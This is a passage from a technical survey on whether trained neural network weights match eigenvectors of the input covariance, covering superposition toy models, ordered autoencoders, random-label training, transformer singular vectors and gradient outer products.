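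With two inputs, one hidden unit, encoder weights (1, −1) and no bias, the outputs are max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If only one input is active, the reconstruction is exact. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two inputs. If each input is active independently with probability p, the average error is p²/3, compared with p/3 − p²/4 for PCA.

| Probability p that an input is active | PCA error | Error with weights (1, −1) |
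|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

With sparse inputs, the network has a tenth of PCA's error, but with dense inputs it has four times PCA's error. The network's weights beat PCA whenever p, the probability that an input is nonzero, is below 4/7. With dense inputs, the toy model does best when it copies PCA, representing one input and replacing the other with its mean. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states that as inputs become sparser, the share of two features' variance that one dimension can explain approaches 1, compared with 1/2 for the best linear decoder.

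In this example the two inputs have equal variance, so every direction is an eigenvector. If the first input is twice as large, the top eigenvector is the first axis and PCA drops the second input. At p = 0.1, PCA still has an error of 0.031, while the encoder weights (1, −1) have an error of 0.005, although their overlap with each eigenvector is only 0.71. A linear hidden layer therefore doesn't guarantee a match with the eigenvectors.

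Networks with more hidden dimensions represent more features. In a replication in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), networks with five hidden dimensions represented 16 or 17 features, and those with 20 represented 41 to 46. In the five-dimensional networks, the average overlap between feature directions (the columns of W) was 0.33. In small models, these columns can form regular polygons. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the network may also leave some features out. If it represents no more features than it has hidden dimensions, their directions can be perpendicular.

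### Correlated features

The early toy models mostly used independent features, whose covariance has little structure to exploit. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained linear and ReLU-output networks on 12 features with correlations arranged in a ring, so that neighbouring features tend to occur together. They compared the networks' WᵀW matrices, a sensible choice because rotating the hidden units doesn't change WᵀW.

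The linear network projected the data onto the leading principal components, as the theory requires. The ReLU-output network depended on the number of hidden dimensions:

- With fewer than six, it closely matched the linear network, and the feature directions followed the circular pattern of the leading components.
- With six to ten, it grouped the features into opposite pairs and used the ReLU to suppress the error that each feature caused in its partner's output.
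- With 12, it had room to represent every feature separately, and WᵀW approached the identity.

Six dimensions are just enough to give each of the six pairs its own axis, which may explain the switch.

PCA benefits from correlations because it can use one feature to help reconstruct another. Suppose two features are always equal and the network has one hidden dimension. With weights (0.71, 0.71), each output gets half its value from its own input and half from the other, which reconstructs the feature exactly. Elhage and colleagues had also tried correlated pairs, but every principal component of their data carried substantial variance, so PCA had to merge features that the network needed to distinguish.

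Weight decay favours the PCA solution because its squared weights have a smaller sum. Using the ReLU to separate features requires each feature direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about the number of features. In a PCA solution, they add up to the number of hidden dimensions. With 12 features and six hidden dimensions, the sum is about 12 for the ReLU solution and 6 for the PCA solution.

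Prieto and colleagues then trained ReLU-output networks on about 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia articles. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. With 200 hidden dimensions, the words' directions formed clusters by meaning. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay restored them. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the 12 months lay on a circle, as did the months in a PCA of the word data.

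A ring of correlations produces a circle in any case, because the eigenvectors are then waves. The circle supports the view that the covariance shapes the weights, but it doesn't show that the network uses the same mechanism for other words. The evidence for the clusters is visual, from two-dimensional maps of the word directions, and doesn't measure overlap with the eigenvectors. The matrices from the 12-feature experiment can be compared directly with PCA, but only on artificial data.

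### Ordered codes for nonlinear autoencoders

When an autoencoder has nonlinear layers on both sides of its code, minimizing the reconstruction error alone does not order the code values by importance, as PCA does. *PCAE* adds two penalties to the reconstruction error to restore an order. It first proves a linear version. Suppose the data are rotated and the variance of each coordinate is multiplied by a weight that increases from the first coordinate to the last. The sum of these products is smallest when the coordinates are the principal components in decreasing order of variance. For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.25 and weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the sum is 3.375 in that order and 7.125 in the reverse order.

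In a nonlinear network this penalty alone would shrink the codes to zero, so a second penalty makes distances between codes match distances along the surface the data lie on. The weights in the first penalty must stay below 2, because the average squared difference between two random codes is twice their variance. Reducing that difference by 1 along a coordinate with weight γ therefore lowers the first penalty by γ/2 and raises the distance penalty by 1. If the match is exact, the method amounts to flattening the surface and then applying PCA.

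The main test was to estimate how many independent factors generate two sets of artificial images. With object shape held fixed, dSprites has four factors, such as position and size, and 3DShapes has five, such as wall colour and viewing angle. All the networks had 16 code values. The estimate for *PCAE* is the number of coordinates needed to explain 99% of the variance.

| Method | dSprites, true value 4 | 3DShapes, true value 5 |
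|---|---|---|
| PCAE | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| PCA-AE | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| ARD-VAE | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| IRMAE | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| PCAE without the variance penalty | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| PCAE without the distance penalty | 12.8 | 14.4 |

The hierarchical autoencoder sums reconstruction errors from the first few code values, as in nested dropout. PCA-AE learns its code values one at a time, ARD-VAE uses a variational model to learn which ones matter, and IRMAE inserts extra linear layers that favour codes of low rank. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the four rival methods were scored by a different measure of each coordinate's importance. The last two rows are less affected by this problem, and they show that both penalties are necessary.

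For real images, the true number of dimensions is unknown. *PCAE* needed 11 coordinates to keep 99% of the variance on MNIST and 16 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A standard estimator based on distances between neighbouring images gave 11 to 13 for MNIST and 17 to 26 for CelebA. Raising the threshold to 99.9% increased the *PCAE* estimates to 14.2 and 27, so the estimate depends on the threshold. A classifier trained on the MNIST codes had an error rate of 1.44%, against 1.57% for the hierarchical autoencoder, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. *PCAE* had a clearer advantage in speed, training on CelebA in 1.4 hours, compared with 15 for the hierarchical autoencoder and 33 for PCA-AE.

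The distance penalty can reach zero only if the data surface can be flattened without stretching. Malthouse's objection also applies if an object in the images turns through a full circle, because its orientation then forms a closed loop, and no single continuous coordinate can represent a loop while preserving distances. Four coordinates would then match the number of factors but would not be enough for an exact code.

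## What eigenvector comparisons show in classifiers and language models

Classifiers and language models are trained to predict labels and words rather than to reproduce their inputs, so the theorems about autoencoders don't apply to them. Their weights still often share eigenvectors with the covariance of their inputs, for reasons that may have little to do with the task.

Suppose a linear network with one hidden unit learns to predict x₁ + x₂ from data with the running example's covariance, diag(4, 1, 0.25). If the weights start small, the first updates turn the encoder toward the covariance between inputs and target, (4, 1, 0), which has an overlap of 0.97 with the top eigenvector because x₁ has the largest variance. By the end of training, the encoder points along (1, 1, 0), the direction that defines the target, and the overlap has fallen to 0.71.

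### Training on random labels

Maennel and colleagues removed the influence of the target by giving every training image a random label. They proved that the first-layer weights then share eigenvectors with the data covariance if the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and the initial weights are drawn from an isotropic distribution.

The proof relies on symmetry under flipping the sign of every input's component along one eigenvector uᵢ. Gaussian inputs and the starting weights have the same distribution after the flip, and random labels are unaffected because they don't depend on the inputs. The first layer affects the output only through the products w·x, which stay the same when both w and x are flipped, and each gradient step adds a multiple of an input to w. Training from flipped weights on flipped data therefore ends at the flipped final weights. The final weights must then be as likely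 as their mirror image, so for any other eigenvector uⱼ, the average of (w·uᵢ)(w·uⱼ) equals its own negative and is zero. Since this holds for every choice of uᵢ, the average of wwᵀ is diagonal in the eigenvector basis.

The argument holds for any number of labels, any learning rate and any design of the later layers, but it fails when the labels depend on the inputs. In the example with target x₁ + x₂, flipping the sign of the first input changes the target to −x₁ + x₂, and the trained weights mix two eigenvectors. The theorem describes an average over many training runs, or a single infinitely wide network, so one finite network will match it only approximately.

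The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are along each eigenvector. Maennel and colleagues measured this by training a small network 50 times on synthetic data with 30 variances from 0.1 to 3.0. The spread of the weights along an eigenvector first rose with the variance of the data and then fell. They saw a similar, less smooth curve on CIFAR-10 with both random and real labels. They suggest, without a formal argument, that the network learns faster along directions with more variance, but that a direction with very large variance would dominate the others, so training keeps the weights along it smaller.

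In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 256 filters, each covering a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, the misalignment score between the filters and the patch eigenvectors stayed far below the score against a random set of directions over 40 passes through the data. This was also true with real labels. A patch of nine pixels gives almost no information about whether the picture shows a cat or a truck, so even real labels are nearly random given the input to a first-layer filter.

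A match between a classifier's first-layer weights and the eigenvectors of the data covariance is evidence that training has encoded the second-order statistics of the inputs in the weights. The match also appears when the labels contain nothing to learn, so it is not evidence that the classifier has learned anything about them.

### Whether the aligned filters are useful

Aligned weights can still speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network, on 20,000 images with random labels, replaced its last layer, and continued on 25,000 other images. Before continuing, they scaled each layer's weights back to their original size, because training tends to enlarge weights, which by itself can speed up later learning. The pretrained network learned the new images faster than a fresh one did, whether their labels were real or random, although its final test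 accuracy on real labels was lower.

They then tested whether the covariance of the filters caused the speed-up. In a small network with one convolutional layer, they replaced the filters learned from random labels with new ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. The new filters gave the same speed-up, within measurement error.

In a further experiment, Maennel and colleagues skipped the random-label training and built each layer's filters from the leading eigenvectors of that layer's input covariance, one layer after another. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a network with three convolutional layers.

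| Layers built from eigenvectors | Training accuracy, 100 steps | Test accuracy, 100 steps | Training accuracy, 1,000 steps | Test accuracy, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31% | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| first | 34% | 33% | 61% | 55% |
| first two | 38% | 37% | 67% | 56% |
| all three | 41% | 40% | 68% | 56% |

With all three layers built this way, the network did as well as one given three layers pre-trained on random labels. The gain in test accuracy shrank from nine points to three as training went on.

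These interventions compare aligned filters with filters that have equal variance in every direction, so they don't separate the effect of the eigenvectors from the effect of unequal variances. A stricter control would keep the variances and rotate the directions at random.

Training on random labels can also hurt later learning. With 50 random classes instead of 5, and slightly different starting weights, the pre-trained VGG16 learned more slowly than a newly initialized one. Many ReLU units in its later layers had become so specialized that they stopped responding once the images changed. In smaller networks, widening the dense layer reduced the problem.

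### Deeper layers

A deeper layer takes its inputs from the activations of the layer before it, which already depend on the labels. Guth and colleagues measured how much of a deep layer's weight variance lies along the leading eigenvectors of its input activations. They used 50 copies of a network with seven hidden layers that reaches 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network's spatial filters are fixed, and it learns only how to combine channels. The eigenvectors come from the uncentred covariance, which suits their model because the model has no bias terms.

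In early layers, the first r activation eigenvectors captured nearly as much weight variance as the first r eigenvectors of the weights, which capture the most possible with r directions. The gap widened in later layers. Guth and colleagues conclude that the labels matter more in deeper layers.

They also projected the weights of one layer onto the first r activation eigenvectors and measured the accuracy of the altered network. The pattern was similar, so in the early layers the network can do without the part of its weights outside the leading activation directions. In a smaller network with three hidden layers, keeping about 30 of a layer's 128 dimensions preserved accuracy when the directions came from the weights themselves. Both projections depend only on a subspace, so they don't show whether individual eigenvectors matter.

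In another test, Guth and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones drawn from Gaussian distributions with the trained weights' estimated covariances. If the new networks were wide enough, they classified CIFAR-10 images about as well as the trained ones. The approximation got worse in narrow networks and on harder data sets.

In a classifier's last layers, the labels can completely determine the activation covariance. Near the end of long training, the activations of all images in a class often converge to the class mean, which is called neural collapse. In *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, Garrod and Keating (2026) analyze a model of an overtrained classifier in which the activations entering the final layers are free variables. When the layers are linear, the class means at the model's best solution are perpendicular and equally long, and every row of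 a weight matrix is a combination of them. Garrod and Keating prove that the eigenvectors of each layer's Hessian are also built from the class means, and they confirm the predictions numerically in standard networks.

In that model, with K classes of equal size, every row of the weight matrix matches an eigenvector perfectly, whatever combination of classes it responds to. This is because the uncentred activation covariance has K equal eigenvalues, so every direction in the span of the class means is an eigenvector. The match is real and comes from the labels, but it can't be used to tell units apart.

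### Singular vectors in language models

In a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, each block has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. The attention part has four weight matrices, called Query, Key, Value and Attention-Output. The feed-forward part has an Up-Projection to a wider layer and a Down-Projection back, and some models add a Gate-Projection. Staats and colleagues compared these matrices with the covariance of their input activations in BERT, Pythia with 410 million parameters, and Llama with 8 billion.

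To decide which singular vectors to expect a match for, they used a result about random matrices. If an m × n matrix with m ≤ n has independent random entries with standard deviation σ, its singular values fill the range

σ√n(1 − √(m/n)) to σ√n(1 + √(m/n)).

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of singular values expected from a large random matrix with independent entries. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.5 times σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the entries and n is 3,072. Untrained weights stay inside this range, so singular values outside it are a sign of training. The lower limit is zero for a square matrix, so only a non-square matrix can have singular values too small to be random.

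The singular vectors that matched activation eigenvectors were mostly those with singular values outside the random range. In the Up-Projection of BERT's block 10, singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum overlapped some eigenvector by more than 0.5, while those in the random range overlapped much less. Overlaps also rose at the upper end of the spectrum of Llama's Query matrix. The singular values of the Attention-Output matrix in Pythia's block 10 stayed within the random range, and its singular vectors had no notable overlaps.

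A large singular value means that the layer amplifies the matching activation direction, and an unusually small one means that the layer suppresses its direction relative to the others.

Some matrices were exceptions to the general pattern. In Llama, the Down-Projection in block 10 had almost no overlap with the eigenvectors for small singular values, and the Value matrix in block 15 had reduced overlap. In Pythia's block 15, the Attention-Output matrix did overlap with the eigenvectors, but only for its largest singular values, and the Down-Projection did not overlap for its small singular values.

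Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, so Staats and colleagues could see when the overlap appeared. There was none at the start. After 1,000 updates, the largest singular vectors of every type of matrix in block 10 had begun to match activation eigenvectors. This match later disappeared for the Attention-Output matrix but grew stronger for the Query, Key and Value matrices. The smallest singular vectors of the feed-forward matrices began to match activation eigenvectors only late in training.

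An early overlap may not be specific to language, since adding inputs to the weights during training should pull the large singular vectors toward the leading eigenvectors in any network. The late matches at small singular values and the loss of the match in the Attention-Output matrix are harder to explain this way. The loss suggests that a match can be temporary.

### Removing singular values

Staats and colleagues also tested whether the matching parts of the matrices matter for prediction. They sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type in Pythia, and measured how much worse the model predicted text from a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth made predictions much worse for every type. For the Query, Key and Value matrices, the effect shrank steadily toward the smaller values. For the Up- and Down-Projections,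 removing the smallest tenth worsened predictions more than removing some of the middle groups, which fits the overlaps at the lower end.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether language models need their small singular values. Hsu and colleagues found in 2022 that they do, while Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that removing some could improve performance. Staats and colleagues traced the difference to whether the values are removed before or after training on a task. When they removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values and then trained it on BoolQ, a data set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy did not change measurably. It fell sharply when they removed the values after training. They suggest that removing small singular values from a finished model could also undo its alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, but they did not test this.

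If removing part of a weight matrix hurts a network, that is only weak evidence that the part was learned, because later layers can come to depend on the details of a random matrix as much as on those of a learned one. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues trained two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, one of them set up so that its weights stayed close to their random starting values. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values had a negligible effect on the ordinary network but clearly hurt the one with nearly random weights. They also removed 80% of the total singular value from the first two layers of two networks. The network that had learned those layers fell from 53.5% to about 50% accuracy, while the one with random, frozen layers fell to chance.

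Removing a tenth of the spectrum also removes matched and unmatched singular vectors together. The experiments show that certain groups of singular values are necessary and that many of those groups contain good matches. Showing that the match itself matters would require comparing matched and unmatched vectors with similar singular values.

### Weighting by the covariance

The eigenvectors of the activations can also be useful even if we don't expect the weights to match them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes how to compare attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The cosine between two heads' weight matrices is the obvious measure, but it may mislead because some of the weights act on directions in which the activations hardly vary.

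In a network whose inputs have the running covariance, two units with weight vectors (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2) mostly agree on real inputs, even though the cosine between their weights is −0.6. The third input, where the weights differ, has a standard deviation of only 0.5, compared with 2 for the first. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input gives (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1), whose cosine is +0.6. The same method works for whole matrices, after projecting them onto the activation eigenvectors and scaling each axis by its standard deviation.

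### Singular vectors of attention heads and features

Many interpretability researchers assume that a language model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, called a feature, and that an activation is a sum of features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when the singular vectors of an attention head would match features in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. Features need not be eigenvectors of the activation covariance.

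An attention head scores how much one word should draw on another by computing rᵀΩs, where r and s are the activations of the first and second words and Ω is the transposed Query matrix times the Key matrix. Each singular value of Ω has a pair of singular vectors, one to compare with r and the other with s.

To observe features directly, Franco and colleagues added an attention head to the toy model of superposition, in which the network had to reconstruct twenty features from ten dimensions. Without the head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions. They then trained the head to attend to a pair of words whenever the first contained one chosen feature and the second contained another. After training, the matrix Ω had one large singular value. Its two singular vectors matched the two chosen features, which had also become perpendicular to all the other features.

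One of their theorems gives the singular vectors exactly. Suppose the head must detect feature x in the first word and y in the second. After training, Ω has rank one, and its left singular vector is proportional to

Σ_X⁻¹x,

where Σ_X is the sum of ffᵀ over all features f that can appear in the first word. The same formula holds for y and the second word. If features occur independently with equal variance, Σ_X is proportional to the activation covariance. The inverse plays the same role as in linear regression, reducing the head's response to directions where other features interfere.

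The formula implies that a singular vector can be close to a covariance eigenvector that is not close to the feature. Suppose Σ_X is diag(4, 1, 0.25) and the feature is (1, 0.5, 0), which has an overlap of 0.89 with the top eigenvector. The singular vector then points along (0.25, 0.5, 0). Its overlap with the feature is 0.8, but its closest eigenvector is the second, with an overlap of 0.89. If the features are spread evenly, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity. The singular vector then points along the feature, even though every direction is an eigenvector of the covariance.

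The match also held for many features at once. In a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the singular vectors of a head trained to respond to 20 pairs of features matched all 20, with larger singular values for the more important pairs. In a smaller model with four pairs, the singular vectors settled in order of importance, the first at around training step 1,500. Real features are less evenly spread than those in the toy model, so Franco and colleagues estimated the unevenness in GPT-2 and imposed similar amounts on the toy features. The average overlap between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75, and undoing the effect of Σ_X⁻¹ raised it further.

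Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match features. If they do, and only a few relevant features are present, a few singular vectors should account for most of the attention score. For this test, they used the score of the attended word minus the average score of the other words. The test sentences mention two people, and the model has to predict which of them receives something. Other researchers had already identified the attention heads involved in this task.

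In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the scores became concentrated on a few singular vectors during training, much as in the toy model. The largest contributions often came from the smallest singular values, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the concentration. In a control experiment, randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values eliminated the concentration. The contributions of one to four singular vectors typically added up to the full score in Pythia, and the number was small for most heads in GPT-2.

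The count of singular vectors is less convincing than the rotation test because positive and negative contributions can cancel. For example, contributions of 3, 2, 1, −2 and −2 sum to 2, so the first alone exceeds the total, although all five are substantial. The rotation test avoids this problem by measuring concentration with absolute values.

These tests show that the heads' singular vectors are special directions for the activations in real models, but not that those directions are features. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may instead match directions that many features share. A random rotation would destroy that kind of match too, so the control doesn't rule it out. The researchers ran no interventions on the language models, but they cite earlier work in which changing activations along such singular vectors altered a model's performance.

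### Comparing weights with gradients

The weights of a classifier may match the directions that affect its output better than the directions in which its inputs vary. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) compares W₁ᵀW₁ with the average gradient outer product. The average gradient outer product is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, multiplied by its own transpose and averaged over examples. Its leading eigenvector is the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output most. For the target x₁ + x₂, the gradient is (1, 1, 0) at every input, and the trained encoder points in the same direction.

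In four classifiers that detected neckties, smiles, rosy cheeks and beard stubble in face photographs, the correlation between the two matrices ranged from 0.97 to 0.998. The leading eigenvectors of both matrices highlighted the relevant part of the photograph, whereas the eigenvectors of the photographs' covariance do not depend on what the classifier detects. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 tables of data, the median correlation was above 0.85.

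Some of this agreement is automatic. The first layer affects the output only through W₁x, so by the chain rule every gradient is a linear combination of the rows of W₁. The gradient matrix therefore equals W₁ᵀMW₁ for some matrix M, and it resembles W₁ᵀW₁ whenever M is close to a multiple of the identity. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, 2025) measured a cosine similarity of 0.915 before training and 1.000 after training in one five-layer linear network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues guarded against this in part by subtracting the starting weights before computing W₁ᵀW₁ for tabular data. The trained matrices also correlated more with the gradients than with the starting matrices.

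A network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy had its largest gradients around the eyes. To test whether it relied on the eyes, Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, and accuracy dropped by 3.66%. When they replaced the eyes instead, it dropped by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. The network therefore relied on the eyes, which a comparison with the covariance eigenvectors could not have revealed.

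In linear networks the relation is exact. If two layers are balanced, meaning W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, the gradient matrix is

W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

So W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of the gradient matrix. Tansley and colleagues proved that with L layers it is the L-th root. Kobayashi and colleagues showed in 2024 that weight decay gradually balances layers that start unbalanced, and Tansley and colleagues used this to prove that the relation then holds in the limit of long training. It also holds for a linear autoencoder with weight decay. In the running example with a decay strength of 0.5, W₁ᵀW₁ is diag(0.875, 0.5, 0) and the gradient matrix is diag(0.77, 0.25, 0). So when the task is to reconstruct the input, the gradient and covariance comparisons give the same eigenvectors.

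### Where the gradient comparison fails

The relation can fail in nonlinear networks. Tansley and colleagues consider the target max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), which two ReLU units can represent exactly by reading one input each, making W₁ᵀW₁ the identity. If the inputs are equally likely to fall in each quadrant, the gradient matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it, and no power of it is a multiple of the identity. Yet the cosine similarity between its square root and the identity is 0.97, so a high similarity doesn't guarantee that the relation holds. Tansley and colleagues note that a wider network can represent the same function and satisfy the relation.

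In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) constructed a case where the gradient matrix and W₁ᵀW₁ are almost unrelated. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly every example is the point (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point only the first two inputs affect the output, so they dominate the average gradient. The other two inputs vary on rare examples, where the network must also fit the much larger term x₃x₄. Weight decay keeps the weights as small as it can while fitting the function, so most of the weight goes to the last two inputs. After a million training steps, the similarity between the two matrices was below 0.07.

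They propose a formula that follows directly from the end of training. With weight decay of strength λ, the weights W of any layer stop changing when λW cancels the slope of the loss. Multiplying this condition by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ,

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. In the constructed case, the similarity between the two sides was 0.994. For a linear autoencoder, the formula is the encoder's slope equation from the weight-decay proof, multiplied by W₁ᵀ.

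Boix-Adsera and colleagues also explain why the gradient matrix usually works. For a class of kernel methods, which predict by comparing examples with one another, the gradient matrix and a version of their formula are sums of the same terms with different weights. On addition modulo 61, the two sets of weights were nearly proportional. On 120 tabular datasets, kernel methods that learned which directions to emphasize averaged 85.1% accuracy with the gradient matrix and 85.2% with their formula, compared with 83.7% without learning directions. So both matrices contain useful information about the task, even outside a neural network.

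The new formula holds wherever training converges, whatever the network has learned, so agreement with it is evidence that the network has converged but not that it has learned any particular feature. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the formula's two sides was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end.
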